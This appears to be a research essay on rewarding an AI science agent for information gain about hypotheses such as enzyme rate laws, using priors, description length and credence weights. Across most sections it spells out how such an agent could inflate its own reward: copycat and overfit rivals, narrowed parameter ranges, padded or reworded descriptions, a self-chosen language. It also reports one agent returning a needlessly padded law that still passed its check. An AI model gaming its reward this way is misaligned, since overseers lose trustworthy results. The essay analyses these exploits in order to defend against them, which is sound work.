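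The overseer can reduce this drawback by hiding part of the past data from the agent. If the agent sees only 10 of the 20 readings, the overseer can test a newcomer on the other 10. A correct newcomer then gains its weight without new measurements, and the agent can't fit N to readings it hasn't seen. This helps only with overfitting, because C still matches H1 on the hidden readings. Each score also gives the agent some information about the hidden readings, so after enough submissions they no longer work as a test.

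An overseer who takes the prior from a judge can count the data twice in a different way. Suppose the data favour H1 over R by 4 to 1. A judge that has seen the data lowers its credence in R from 0.5 to 0.2, which is correct. If the overseer then treats 0.2 as the prior and multiplies by the likelihoods again, R's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.059, and the reward for refuting it drops from 0.32 bits to 0.087. The judge therefore has to give its credence without seeing the data, which is hard to arrange if it read about the experiment in training.

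### The agent also writes the parameter priors

A registered hypothesis also needs a range of possible values for each of its constants, and in *Model Discovery Agent* the LLM that proposes a law can set these ranges too. The marginal likelihood depends on the range because it averages the likelihood over all the values in it. If a constant could be anywhere from 0 to 100 but the law fits the data only within a stretch 1 unit wide, the average is about a hundredth of what it would be over that stretch alone.

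Suppose R has a weight of 0.01 with that wide range for its inhibition constant. If the agent has seen the data, it can narrow the declared range to the 1 unit that fits. Z(R) rises about a hundredfold, R's weight rises to 0.50, and the reward for refuting it rises from 0.0145 bits to 1 bit. R still makes the same predictions at its best-fitting value. The agent could get the same result by lowering Z(H1), for example by declaring ranges ten times too wide for both of H1's constants.

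Murphy notes that narrowing the bounds around a fit can inflate the evidence, and suggests two safeguards. The first is to set the bounds from the mechanism and its physical units before anyone sees the results. For substrate inhibition, an overseer could look up typical constants for similar enzymes, but there would be nothing to look up for a mechanism the agent has just invented. The second is to score new bounds only on later data, which is the same as the registration rule.

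BIC partly avoids this problem because it omits the terms that depend on the declared range, so the agent gains nothing by narrowing a range that already contains the best-fitting value. In Murphy's comparison on twelve reactions, the version with BIC had a third of the error of a version that averaged over the declared ranges. But the two versions also differed in other ways, and better predictions don't show that BIC estimates the marginal likelihood more accurately. BIC is also a large-sample approximation, and the terms it omits can matter when there are few measurements.

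### Wrong parameter priors in simulated memory experiments

Parameter priors can mislead an experimenter even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated 1,600 experiments on how people forget. Each experiment had to decide between two laws for the probability that a participant recalls an item after x seconds:

Power law: a × (x + 1)^(−b)

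Exponential law: a × e^(−bx)

The constant a is the probability of recall at the start, and b sets the speed of forgetting. Each law had a prior of 0.5, which was correct because each generated half of the data. The priors on a and b were also correct for the simulated participants in half of the experiments, but came from a different population in the other half.

Sloman and colleagues compared a fixed schedule of ten delays between 0 and 99 seconds with adaptive design, which picks each delay for its expected information gain about which law is true. With correct parameter priors, both methods moved steadily towards the true law, and adaptive design was faster. With wrong priors, both initially favoured the wrong law, and adaptive design made the error worse. In one of the two cases with wrong priors, the results could mislead an experimenter for at least 80 trials, far longer than many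 real experiments last.

A calculation with the paper's priors shows how this happens. In this example, participants forget exponentially but slowly, recalling about half the items after 20 seconds. The mismatched prior treats every value of a and b between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For most of those values, the exponential law predicts almost no recall after 20 seconds, and its average forecast is only 2.5%, compared with 16% for the power law. Both forecasts are far too low, but the first item a participant remembers at that delay favours the power law 6 to 1, even though the exponential law is true.

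Adaptive design makes this worse because it selects the delays where the two laws' forecasts differ most. When the forecasts rest on wrong values of the constants, those delays can be the most misleading. Enough data eventually correct the constants and then the choice of law, but a design focused on telling the laws apart may be slow to collect the data needed to correct the constants.

An agent rewarded for realised information gain would receive more if an error, such as a badly chosen range for H1's constants or a faulty instrument, first moved the credence in H1 the wrong way. Suppose the badly chosen range lowers that credence from 0.5 to 0.05, and later data raise it to 0.99. The agent then receives 4.9 bits in total, compared with 0.92 bits for going straight from 0.5 to 0.99.

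In the same study, adaptive design beat the fixed schedule even with wrong priors when the simulated experimenter already knew the right law and only had to estimate its constants. An overseer could therefore have the agent use its first measurements to estimate each law's constants, and reward refutations only afterwards. Sloman and colleagues cite an earlier study of how people choose between money now and money later, in which three quarters of each experiment went to estimating constants. They also tried choosing delays that would be informative about the law and its constants together, but this didn't help consistently. They advise simulating the experiment in advance with several kinds of participant to check that it finds the true law for each. An overseer could do the same for each set of parameter ranges an agent submits, since it requires only computing time.

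### When every hypothesis in the pool is wrong

The weights add up to 1 even if all the hypotheses are false. Suppose the enzyme slowly breaks down during each run, which neither H1 nor R allows for. If H1's predictions are wrong but R's are worse, by 3 to 1 on each observation, then after 20 observations H1 has a weight of 0.9999999997. The weights compare the hypotheses with one another, so the overseer needs a separate check on whether any of them fits. (A catch-all hypothesis is another approach, with difficulties of its own.)

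Shah and Kartik include such a check in CARTOGRAPH, their system for choosing experiments, which can refuse to name any model. After each experiment it calculates

ρ = misfit of the best-fitting model / size of the data's main features.

In Shah and Kartik's drug tests, the main features include the peak concentration in the blood and how fast it falls at the end. CARTOGRAPH names a model only if ρ is below a threshold and the model beats the second-best model's BIC by a set margin. If ρ later rises above the threshold, CARTOGRAPH withdraws that choice. Shah and Kartik set the threshold so that, when the true model is in the pool, about 95% of cases would pass.

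They tried this with a pool of three models of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. In three simulated cases where the true mechanism was not in the pool, CARTOGRAPH named a model early but withdrew it in later rounds, when ρ rose to between 0.26 and 0.34, above the threshold of 0.25. In a fourth case, with the true mechanism in the pool, ρ stayed at 0.13 and the system kept its answer. But with a threshold of 0.30, the system would have kept one of the three wrong answers, and with 0.35 it would have kept all three.

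The best model's uncertainty about its own predictions didn't work as a substitute. It stayed low in all four cases, because a false model can make confident predictions.

Real data suggest that inadequate pools are common. Shah and Kartik took 96 series of measurements of chemicals in the body from a US Environmental Protection Agency database. In 88 of them, at least one of the three models could not be fitted.

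Shah and Kartik also audited 40 claims of success by A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that makes inorganic materials. A later manual analysis had confirmed 36 of the claims and found 4 inconclusive. The audit flagged all 4 inconclusive claims and 4 of the confirmed ones. This is encouraging, but 4 inconclusive cases are very few. They had also set the threshold so that 95% of the confirmed full successes would pass, which partly guaranteed the high pass rate. A simpler check, based only on how much of the sample was the intended material, flagged as many claims in each group as the audit did.

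An overseer could suspend payment after a refusal, so that the agent would earn nothing until someone added a hypothesis that fits. While ρ is above the threshold, refuting R would reveal little about the enzyme, because H1 is false too. Suspending payment wouldn't stop the copycat, since H1 and C both fit the data well. N would defeat the check, because the formula uses the best fit in the pool and N fits every past reading exactly, so ρ would be zero however badly H1 and R fit. To prevent this, the overseer would have to calculate ρ for each hypothesis using only readings taken after it was registered.

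## Weighting rivals by the length of their description

A copycat rival fits the past data exactly as well as the law it copies, but it takes longer to write down, because someone has to state the exception. An overseer can charge for the extra text. If every hypothesis is written in one fixed language and L(h) is the number of bits that h takes, the prior credence is proportional to

2^(−L(h)).

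Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its credence. These weights can act as probabilities only if their sum is finite. Kraft's inequality guarantees that they add up to at most 1 if the language is prefix-free, meaning that no complete description is the beginning of a longer one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains the converse, that any probability distribution defines a code that uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an item of probability p. Choosing a language for hypotheses therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

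The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who suggested in 1964 that the ultimate model of a sequence of data is the shortest program that prints it. The length of that program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives one reason why this is not a practical method: no program can find the shortest program for every data set. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle (MDL), which dates from 1978, uses more limited languages where the search is feasible. It picks the hypothesis with the smallest total

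L(h) + L(D|h), where L(D|h) = −log₂ p(D|h).

The second term is the number of bits needed to write the data D using h. A hypothesis that fits better has a smaller second term. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) points out that the two terms are directly comparable because both are in bits, and that the hypothesis with the smallest total also has the highest posterior.

### What length adds to fit

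The copycat C follows H1 except at 31 °C and pH 6.2, where it predicts that the reaction stops. Picking one temperature and one pH from lists of 100 values each takes 13.3 bits. Suppose the "except" clause brings C's extra description length to 20 bits. C's odds against H1 are then 1 to 2²⁰, which gives C a credence of about one in a million. A decisive test of C has an expected information gain of 0.00002 bits, and refuting C earns 0.0000014 bits, compared with 1 bit under equal priors.

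Writing more copycats hardly helps the agent. Refuting all 10,000 exceptions of this form in turn would earn 0.014 bits in total.

Weighting by length also penalizes N, the rival that copies 20 past readings together with their random errors. Copying the errors improves N's fit by about 14.4 bits, but writing them down at 4 bits each adds 80 bits to its description, leaving N about 66 bits behind H1. Unlike the Bayesian information criterion, a description length covers every number in the formula. A more efficient way of writing the errors wouldn't put N ahead. If H1 is true, no code for the readings is shorter on average than the one defined by H1's probabilities, so the expected improvement in N's fit can't exceed the bits added to its description.

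An overseer who penalizes length can therefore let old data count in favour of a new hypothesis, which the registration rule did not allow. Suppose a correct new law gives each of 20 old readings three times the probability that H1 does. Together, the readings favour the new law by 31.7 bits. If the law takes 20 bits more than H1 to write, it starts 11.7 bits ahead, whereas under the registration rule it needed five new measurements to overtake H1.

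### Counting the bits in an enzyme law

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a method that searches every formula up to a given size and ranks the formulas by description length. Its code treats a formula as a tree whose nodes are operators, variables and constants. A tree with k nodes and n distinct symbols takes k × log₂ n bits, because there are n^k ways to fill the nodes. Fitted constants take extra bits, depending on their size and on how precisely the data determine them. In the next table, which omits these extra bits, x is the substrate concentration and the other letters are constants.

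| Law | Formula | Nodes | Distinct symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, textbook form | V × x / (K + x) | 7 | 5 | 16.3 |
| H1, rearranged | x / (a + x / b) | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| R, textbook form | V × x / (K + x + x × x / J) | 13 | 5 | 30.2 |
| R, rearranged | a / (b / x + c + x) | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| S | a / (b + x) | 5 | 4 | 10 |

In textbook form, R (substrate inhibition) is 13.9 bits longer than H1, so its odds are 1 to 15,625 and refuting it earns 0.00009 bits. Rearranging the laws algebraically narrows the gap to 4 bits, which raises the odds to 1 to 16 and the reward for refuting R to 0.087 bits. The reward grows almost a thousandfold even though the laws still make the same predictions.

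S, the strawman in which the reaction runs fastest with no substrate, has a shorter description than H1. Length alone therefore favours S by 16 to 1, and an agent that refuted it decisively would earn 4.1 bits. Because a length prior penalises only contrived strawmen, simple ones have to be ruled out with data. Three runs without substrate, each favouring H1 by 9 to 1, would cut the odds of S to about 1 to 46. Often the evidence against a simple rival is common knowledge that nobody entered in the log. For example, "Temperature has no effect" is a very short hypothesis, but everyone knows that boiling destroys most enzymes. The overseer would have to add such knowledge to the data by hand.

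Desmond's own results include a formula of this kind. Cosmologists think the early universe went through a burst of rapid expansion called inflation, and effectively only three measured numbers constrain the energy curve that drove it. The formula with the shortest total description was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond thinks is unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. The well-known Starobinsky model ranked 1,272nd.

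### Why the choice of language matters

The usual defence of description length is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(D) − K_B(D)| ≤ c for every D,

where K is the length of the shortest program that prints D. The proof is short: any program in B can run in A if an interpreter for B comes first, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program.

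For a long enough sequence of data, c is negligible. As Grünwald notes, the theorem says little about small samples. In a prior, c also sits in an exponent. An interpreter of only 125 bytes is 1,000 bits long, and with a constant that size, a change of language could shift the gap between two hypotheses by as much as 2,000 bits. C and H1 differ by 20. The theorem therefore doesn't even determine which of them is more probable. (Hypotheses in the form of neural networks have the same problem. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that universal codes exist for them, but these too agree only up to an additive constant.)

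Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage a bad choice of prior can do. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a length-based prior over all computable environments. They prove that one can scale down any such prior, give the freed weight to any single environment, and still have a universal prior. In one example, the chosen environment gets 99.9% of the weight.

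The same trick works on the enzyme. In a new language, the single bit 0 can mean C, and 1 followed by any description from the old language can keep that description's meaning. The new language can still express everything the old one could, with one extra bit. But C now takes 1 bit while H1 takes 15, so the odds favor C over H1 by 16,384 to 1, and refuting C earns 14 bits.

Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" relies on something very like a copycat. It assigns most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this environment, so the environment's weight never falls. AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold. For a threshold of 0.001, the language used to define this prior needs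 an interpreter of at most 10 bits to run ordinary programs.

One could require a short interpreter in both directions. An interpreter written in the ordinary language is longer because it has to include the policy. But Leike and Hutter object that such a rule "just pushes the choice" onto the reference language used for the comparison.

### What an agent can do to the lengths

An agent that picks the language can set its own reward. An overseer would presumably notice a one-bit code for C, but an added operator is less conspicuous. In Desmond's code, tan(x) has a shorter description than sin(x)/cos(x) if tan is among the permitted operators. An agent could propose an operator for "reaction rate under standard conditions" whose definition includes the gap at 31 °C and pH 6.2. C would then need only a few symbols, while H1 would need the full formula.

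A shared code library has the same effect. If the overseer counts the library once, it adds the same length to every hypothesis and cancels out of the odds, so the exception inside it no longer counts against C. The overseer should instead count the full length of every library function that a hypothesis calls. That penalizes some honest reuse too heavily, but C's 20 bits count against it again. The same applies to a prompt, if the description length depends on what a model has already read.

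The agent can also lengthen H1 without changing C, for instance by multiplying H1 by a complicated expression that always equals 1. H1's predictions don't change, and C can still use the short version.

| Redundant bits in H1 | Credence in C | Reward for refuting C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000014 bits |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0014 bits |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 30 | 0.999 | 10 bits |
| 40 | 0.999999 | 20 bits |

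Twenty redundant bits restore even odds, and beyond that point each further bit of padding earns the agent about one more.

Padding also occurs when nobody gains from it. Desmond describes a test in which six programs had to recover a formula from data that followed a bell curve. The exhaustive search found it with 7 nodes, while another program, Operon, used 11 because it added superfluous constants. With five distinct symbols, those four extra nodes alone would divide its weight by 625. The *Model Discovery Agent* also padded an enzyme law that involved an inhibitor and temperature. After 15 measurements, it returned the true law multiplied by three unnecessary fitted factors. The result still passed the benchmark's accuracy test, so a check on predictions would not have exposed the padding.

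### Fixing the language and searching for shorter forms

The overseer can at least fix the language before the agent starts, including the operators, the library and how numbers are written. Someone with no stake in the reward should choose it, and nobody should revise it after seeing the data. The choice may sometimes matter less than the theory allows. Desmond ranked the inflation formulas with two sets of operators, and the same formula came first under both. An overseer could also repeat the calculation in several languages fixed beforehand and give the lowest reward, so a rival would have to be short in all of them.

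Hypotheses can be padded even in a fixed language, so the overseer needs an independent search for shorter versions of each one. In a general-purpose language, this search gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest version, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The overseer can therefore prove that a hypothesis was padded by finding a shorter version, but can't rule out padding just because the search found none.

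The overseer should search hardest for a shorter form of H1, the favoured hypothesis. Missing one makes every rival too probable, so the agent earns too much, whereas missing a shorter form of R means the agent earns too little for refuting R. The overseer can also catch the padding in the table by deleting the exception from C. This leaves a working copy of H1, so H1 can't really be longer than C.

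For small formulas in a restricted language, the search can be exhaustive. Desmond's method generates every formula up to about 10 nodes, including equivalent forms that differ in length, in roughly 200 hours of processor time. The rearranged forms of H1 and R are within that limit. However, the processor time grows exponentially with formula size, and the version Desmond describes handles only one input variable, while the enzyme benchmark has seven. Desmond expects a rewritten version to reach about 13 nodes and to accept several variables.

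### Code length under a language model

A frozen language model also defines a code. If the model assigns a text probability p, the text's code length is log₂(1/p) bits. The agent can't redefine the operators, because the model's training has fixed them. Such a code measures how familiar a hypothesis is as well as how simple it is.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, built a small version of this for formulas. They compare sin(x) + sin(y) with sin(sin(x + y)). Both have the same number of nodes and the same operators, so they have the same length when the overseer counts symbols. A physicist would still expect the sum of sines more often than the nested sine. Bartlett and colleagues therefore trained a simple language model on well-known scientific equations, so that the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols above it in the formula's tree.

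Desmond later applied this kind of prior to inflation, training it on almost all the published theories. Formulas such as θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²), which Desmond considers more reasonable, replaced the tower of exponentials in first place. But the two sets of operators no longer produced the same top-ranked formula.

Familiarity would mostly help in the enzyme example. Substrate inhibition is in the textbooks, so a large language model should assign R's formula a fairly high probability despite its length, and C's exception a low one. A correct but unfamiliar mechanism would get a lower weight for being unfamiliar, as it does with text scores.

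The agent can also change a hypothesis's weight by changing its wording. Replacing a common word with a synonym that the model considers an eighth as likely adds 3 bits to the description, so seven such changes in H1 add 21 bits, enough to bring C slightly above even odds. The overseer can reduce this problem by scoring a program in a standard format instead of English prose, and by having someone other than the agent write the final text. The overseer also has to keep the agent's own reports out of the model's prompt. If an earlier report mentioned the exception at 31 °C and pH 6.2, the model will assign it a higher probability, and C's extra length will shrink.

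### Counting parameters instead

Model Discovery Agent has an optional prior that is much simpler to compute. It weights each law in proportion to exp(−λm), where m is the law's number of free parameters and λ is a constant tuned on validation data.

The number of free parameters does not depend on the choice of operators, but counting them penalises the wrong rival. H1 has two free parameters and R has three. C also has two, because its temperature and pH are fixed numbers in the text. With λ = 1 and equal fit, refuting R earns 0.45 bits and refuting C still earns 1 bit. The agent could also make both R and C more probable by adding a redundant parameter to H1.

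Parameter counts can mislead even when everyone is honest. Grünwald describes a comparison of Fechner's law and Stevens's law, two laws from psychophysics that relate the intensity of a stimulus, such as a light, to its perceived intensity. Each law has two parameters. Researchers generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of cases, even though the data came from Fechner's law, because Stevens's law is flexible enough to fit more patterns of noise.

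The modern form of MDL corrects for this by measuring how well a whole family of curves can fit random data, which doesn't depend on how the family is written down. It doesn't help with the copycat, though, because C and H1 are equally flexible at every setting in the past data and so get the same penalty. Only a penalty on the length of the hypothesis's text separates them, and that penalty depends on the language the text is written in.

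### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define KL-KSA, an agent that acts to maximise its expected information gain about an unknown world. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that give the probability of each observation after each action. They are most interested in the case where the hypotheses are all the computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's length-based prior. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the formula for the expected information gain, which is the same as for the enzyme test but applied to a much larger pool of hypotheses.

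Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It doesn't mistake noise for information, and it avoids traps it could never leave.

The definition works for any countable set of hypotheses and any prior, but what the agent learns depends on the set. The convergence proofs in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assume that the true environment is in the class and starts with a positive weight. The class of all computable environments meets this condition if the world is computable. A pool that a research agent writes may omit the true hypothesis, in which case the agent won't find it, however much information it gains about the hypotheses in the pool.

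Protection against noise also weakens when the agent writes the hypotheses in the pool. A coin toss carries no information if it is random under every hypothesis. But an agent could write two rivals, one predicting heads and the other tails. If they got equal weights, the agent would earn 1 bit from the toss, and it could repeat this for the next one. The class of all computable environments, by contrast, already includes the hypothesis that the coin is fair, which has nearly all the weight after enough tosses.

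KL-KSA can increase its information gain only by choosing better actions, because it doesn't control the hypothesis class or the prior. A research agent that also writes the hypotheses can increase its reward by changing their text. The theorems therefore support rewarding information gain when the overseer controls the hypothesis pool and the description language, but not when the agent does.

Even then, a badly chosen language is still a problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate AIXI's trouble with bad priors, and an agent that seeks information would have a reason to test the threat in the dogmatic prior. But it would also use experiments on every copycat that happened to get a high weight in that language. The guarantees are about long-run behaviour, and the enzyme benchmark allows only 25 measurements.

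The ideal agent is also impossible to build. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that an algorithm can converge on a nearly optimal policy, but it can't compute how close it is at any given moment.

### If the true hypothesis is long

A prior that favours short hypotheses will do badly if the truth is complicated, as it often is in biology. Desmond's results show that this can happen in physics too. On 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies, a shorter formula beat the Friedmann equation, the standard law for how fast the universe expands, by odds of 1,240 to 1. On 1,590 supernovae, another shorter formula beat it by 136 to 1. Desmond doesn't conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. All three formulas behave almost identically over the range of the data, so their lengths decided the ranking.

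In a similar study of how galaxies rotate, the method gave nearly all its probability to formulas that behave one way at very low accelerations. It did the same on data simulated from a law that behaves differently there, so the result on the real data is weak evidence about which law is true.

Grünwald replies that MDL is a strategy for learning from small samples and doesn't assume that simple models are more likely to be true. A simple model often predicts better when data are few, even if the world is complicated, and the method moves to more complex models as data accumulate. This is a good defence of MDL as a way to choose a model for prediction, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to use 2^(−L) as a credence, because a credence is an estimate of how likely a hypothesis is to be true.

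A better argument for some penalty on length is that only finitely many hypotheses have any given length, but there is no limit to how long a hypothesis can be. If the credences add up to 1, only finitely many hypotheses can have a credence above any given positive level, so very long hypotheses must on the whole be improbable. This doesn't justify halving the credence for every extra bit or show that a particular long rival is less probable than a particular short one.

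The length penalty is fixed, so enough data can outweigh it. A true law that is 20 bits longer than its rival catches up after 13 readings if each favours it by 3 to 1. The Friedmann equation has not caught up in Desmond's rankings because the existing data barely distinguish it from the shorter formulas. An experiment outside the range of those data could distinguish them, but a reward based on expected gain under the length prior would undervalue it. At odds of 1,240 to 1, even a decisive test would have an expected gain of only 0.009 bits.

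## How credence weights favour established hypotheses over new ones

Because nobody believes strawmen, credence weights lower the reward for testing them. They also lower the reward for testing a good new idea, because hardly anybody believes it at first.

### How a new hypothesis goes untested

Under a new hypothesis, M, the enzyme works faster for a few minutes after contact with a lot of substrate. Under the two established laws, H1 (the rate levels off) and R (the rate drops at high concentration), the rate depends only on present conditions. Suppose M has a credence of 0.001 and H1 and R share the rest equally. A decisive test of M then has an expected information gain of 0.011 bits, while a decisive test between H1 and R has an expected gain of about 1 bit, nearly ninety times as much. An agent that follows the reward therefore tests H1 against R. The test uses fresh enzyme, and M leaves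 open which law holds for fresh enzyme, so the result doesn't change M's credence.

The agent may still test M once it has settled the question between H1 and R. If each test between H1 and R gives the wrong result one time in ten, the first test has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Once one law is three results ahead, the expected gain from another test is only 0.003 bits, and the decisive test of M, at 0.011 bits, becomes the better choice. But a laboratory seldom runs out of open questions about established hypotheses. As long as it has questions worth more than 0.011 bits each, it never tests M, and M's credence stays at 0.001.

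Scoring one experiment at a time strengthens this bias against new hypotheses. To test M, the agent has to wash the substrate off the enzyme within seconds, and it needs a cheap trial run to find out how. The trial run gives no evidence about whether M is true, so its expected gain is zero. Suppose M's credence is 0.1, which makes the decisive test worth 0.47 bits. Suppose also that the agent could instead run tests on two other questions, worth 0.2 bits each. The trial run and the test of M together have an expected gain of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.4 for the two other tests. But an agent that scores only the next experiment compares 0 with 0.2 and never does the trial run. Established hypotheses are less affected because somebody has usually worked out how to test them.

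An overseer can fix this by training the agent on the total reward for a series of experiments, so that the trial run gets credit for the later gain. That doesn't help when M's credence is 0.001, because the total reward for the two experiments would still be only 0.011 bits.

### When the low reward is right

If the credences are calibrated, an overseer should want M to wait. Among 1,000 unrelated hypotheses with a credence of 0.001 each, about one is true. Testing them all decisively would take 1,000 experiments and yield about 11 bits of information. The same number of decisive experiments on questions at even odds would yield 1,000 bits. Most new ideas are wrong, and a reward that didn't account for this would waste most of the laboratory's time.

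So the low reward does harm only if new ideas are given too little credence, or if discoveries have value that bits don't measure.

If a careful reader of the evidence would give M a credence of 0.05, its decisive test is worth 0.29 bits, but at a stated credence of 0.001 the formula still gives 0.011. (Realised gain partly corrects this if the agent knows better than the overseer, since it rewards justified dissent.)

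The second possibility doesn't require any error in the credences. Information gain treats all hypotheses alike, so settling which of two textbook laws fits one enzyme can earn as much as discovering a new kind of enzyme behaviour. An overseer who values the discovery more could add an extra reward whenever a new hypothesis proves true. To make the test of M as attractive as a 1-bit test, the extra reward would have to be about 990 bits, but this would add only 0.001 bits to the average reward for a strawman whose right credence is one in a million. As with other large rewards for surprises, the overseer should give it only after someone else has repeated the result.

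### Whether scientists underrate unfamiliar ideas

Bao and colleagues collected the largest body of evidence on how scientists judge hypotheses written by AI. They compared hypotheses from models and scientists, and also sent authors of recent preprints five AI-written hypotheses each about the puzzle in their own paper. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which scored novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea on a nine-point scale.

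The scientists gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. When the similarity was 0.1 higher, scientists rated a hypothesis about 0.34 points more probable and about 0.32 points less novel. These comparisons are between hypotheses that the same scientist rated, so the differences don't arise from some scientists rating more generously than others.

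Probability also mattered most when the scientists chose which ideas to adopt. One extra point of probability raised willingness to adopt by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for probable ideas was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments in those fields are expensive. Much of science therefore already favours probable ideas without using a formula to weight them.

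Scientists may have good reason to favour hypotheses that resemble their own, though. A scientist who has studied a problem for years has presumably picked a hypothesis that the evidence supports, so similar ones should be true more often than average. The survey can't show how much of the effect is bias and how much is knowledge, because nobody tested the hypotheses. That would require following up the ratings to see whether unfamiliar hypotheses proved true more often than the scientists expected.

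Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, but they didn't rate them as less probable. So an overseer should ask experts how likely a rival hypothesis is to be true, rather than whether they would work on it.

Using a model as the judge doesn't obviously help. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same hypotheses, and the correlation with the scientists' ratings didn't exceed 0.35 for any quality. The models matched the scientists best on probability. The models' ratings clustered slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly changed this. If such a judge's credences clustered in the same way, both new ideas and strawmen would get plenty of reward.

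Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses in biology or social science that a scientist had rated as differing in probability, the model correctly predicted which one was rated higher in 67% of pairs. This is an improvement for an overseer who wants credences that separate likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. But a model trained to match scientists' ratings will also learn any bias in them, including a preference for familiar ideas, unless someone corrects the ratings against experimental results.

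### Simulated scientists who experiment at random

Some researchers doubt that hypotheses should guide the choice of experiments at all. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists who choose experiments, build theories and share their findings. The paper was a preprint for several years before *Collective Intelligence* published it in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026).

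Each simulated world has 20 or 100 measurable properties, and its objects fall into clusters with similar properties. In an experiment, a scientist fixes the value of one property and records some or all of the others. A theory is a small neural network that has to summarise the data in three or six numbers and reconstruct the rest from them. The scientists choose experiments in several ways:

- Confirmation: close to an earlier observation that their theory explains well.
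- Falsification: close to one that it explains badly.
- Disagreement: close to one about which their theory and a colleague's make very different predictions.
- Novelty: as far as possible from everything observed so far.
- Random choice.

In the preprint's main set of 9,060 simulations, choosing experiments at random led to the theories that best described the whole world. Confirmation did worst, and disagreement, the method closest to a reward for separating rival hypotheses, also did clearly worse than random choice. The simulated scientists would have concluded the opposite from the data they had collected. Confirmation and disagreement gathered a narrow set of observations that were easy to explain, so the resulting theories were the most accurate on those data. Starting the scientists with theories trained on up to 100 random observations each didn't change the ranking.

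Some of the model's assumptions favour random choice. The model scores theories on a representative sample of the world, and random experiments give scientists the same kind of sample to learn from. It also scores every scientist on the whole world, so nobody benefits from specialising, as Dubova and colleagues acknowledge. The disagreement method finds a past observation on which two theories differ, even if both are poor, and runs a new experiment near it. It doesn't use credences or calculate information gain.

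Jessica Hullman raised a more basic difficulty in her 2022 blog post *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* Choosing experiments at random requires first deciding what the possible experiments are, and that decision already depends on a theory. In the enzyme example, an agent could pick the concentration, temperature and pH at random for years without discovering M, because the enzyme's recent history isn't among the settings. One commenter objected that science aims for useful accuracy, and that finding a robust explanation is worth more than confirming that there is no pattern. Dubova replied on the post that she and her co-authors had expected falsification and disagreement to do best, but could not find any conditions in their model where they did. She doesn't advise scientists to give up designed experiments, however, and told the Santa Fe Institute that it is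 too early for that.

*An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with more realistic worlds. The data came from four established models of human cognition, including one of how people choose between gambles, and the researchers fitted a simple statistical formula to the results. Choosing experiments where two versions of the formula disagreed most did worse than random choice for all four models. Falsification did better than random choice for one model and worse for the other three. The researchers attribute the poor results to experiments that covered too little of the range of possibilities.

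These findings seem to conflict with Murphy's enzyme tests, where choosing measurements by weighted disagreement beat random choice. A likely reason is that Murphy's system often had the true law in its pool or could add it, whereas neither of Musslick and colleagues' formulas could match the cognitive models exactly. Sloman and colleagues found that wrong priors on a law's constants can mislead an experimenter in a similar way. Experiments that separate the hypotheses in the pool are efficient if one of them is nearly right, but random experiments are more likely to reveal that none is.

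Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, extend the model to ask whose theories scientists should copy. Scientists in this version can copy parts of a colleague's theory, and a setting controls how strongly they prefer theories that fit the available data well. In 2,301 simulations, groups with a strong preference discarded bad theories quickly but explored fewer alternatives and failed to find better ones. They also overestimated their theories more. This version scores each community only on the part of the world it studies, which avoids one of the objections to the earlier model.

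Weights based on fit to past data could have the same effect if the agent also collects its data where the established laws work. The simulated scientists do this to varying degrees, experimenting mostly where their theory has predicted well. An agent rewarded for separating H1 from R would at least look for places where one of them fails, but not for places where both fail.

### Where a newcomer's credence comes from

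Bayes' rule updates the credence of an existing hypothesis but doesn't set the starting credence of a new one. If the credences of the existing hypotheses already add up to 1, a new hypothesis starts at zero, and no evidence can raise it.

The usual remedy is to take the new hypothesis's credence from the catch-all hypothesis. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all in 1970 as a way for a Bayesian to keep an open mind, but thought it should have no numerical credence. Kyle Stanford later gave a reason to take it seriously. Scientists have repeatedly accepted theories while failing to think of the ones that would replace them. Stanford calls these missed theories "unconceived alternatives".

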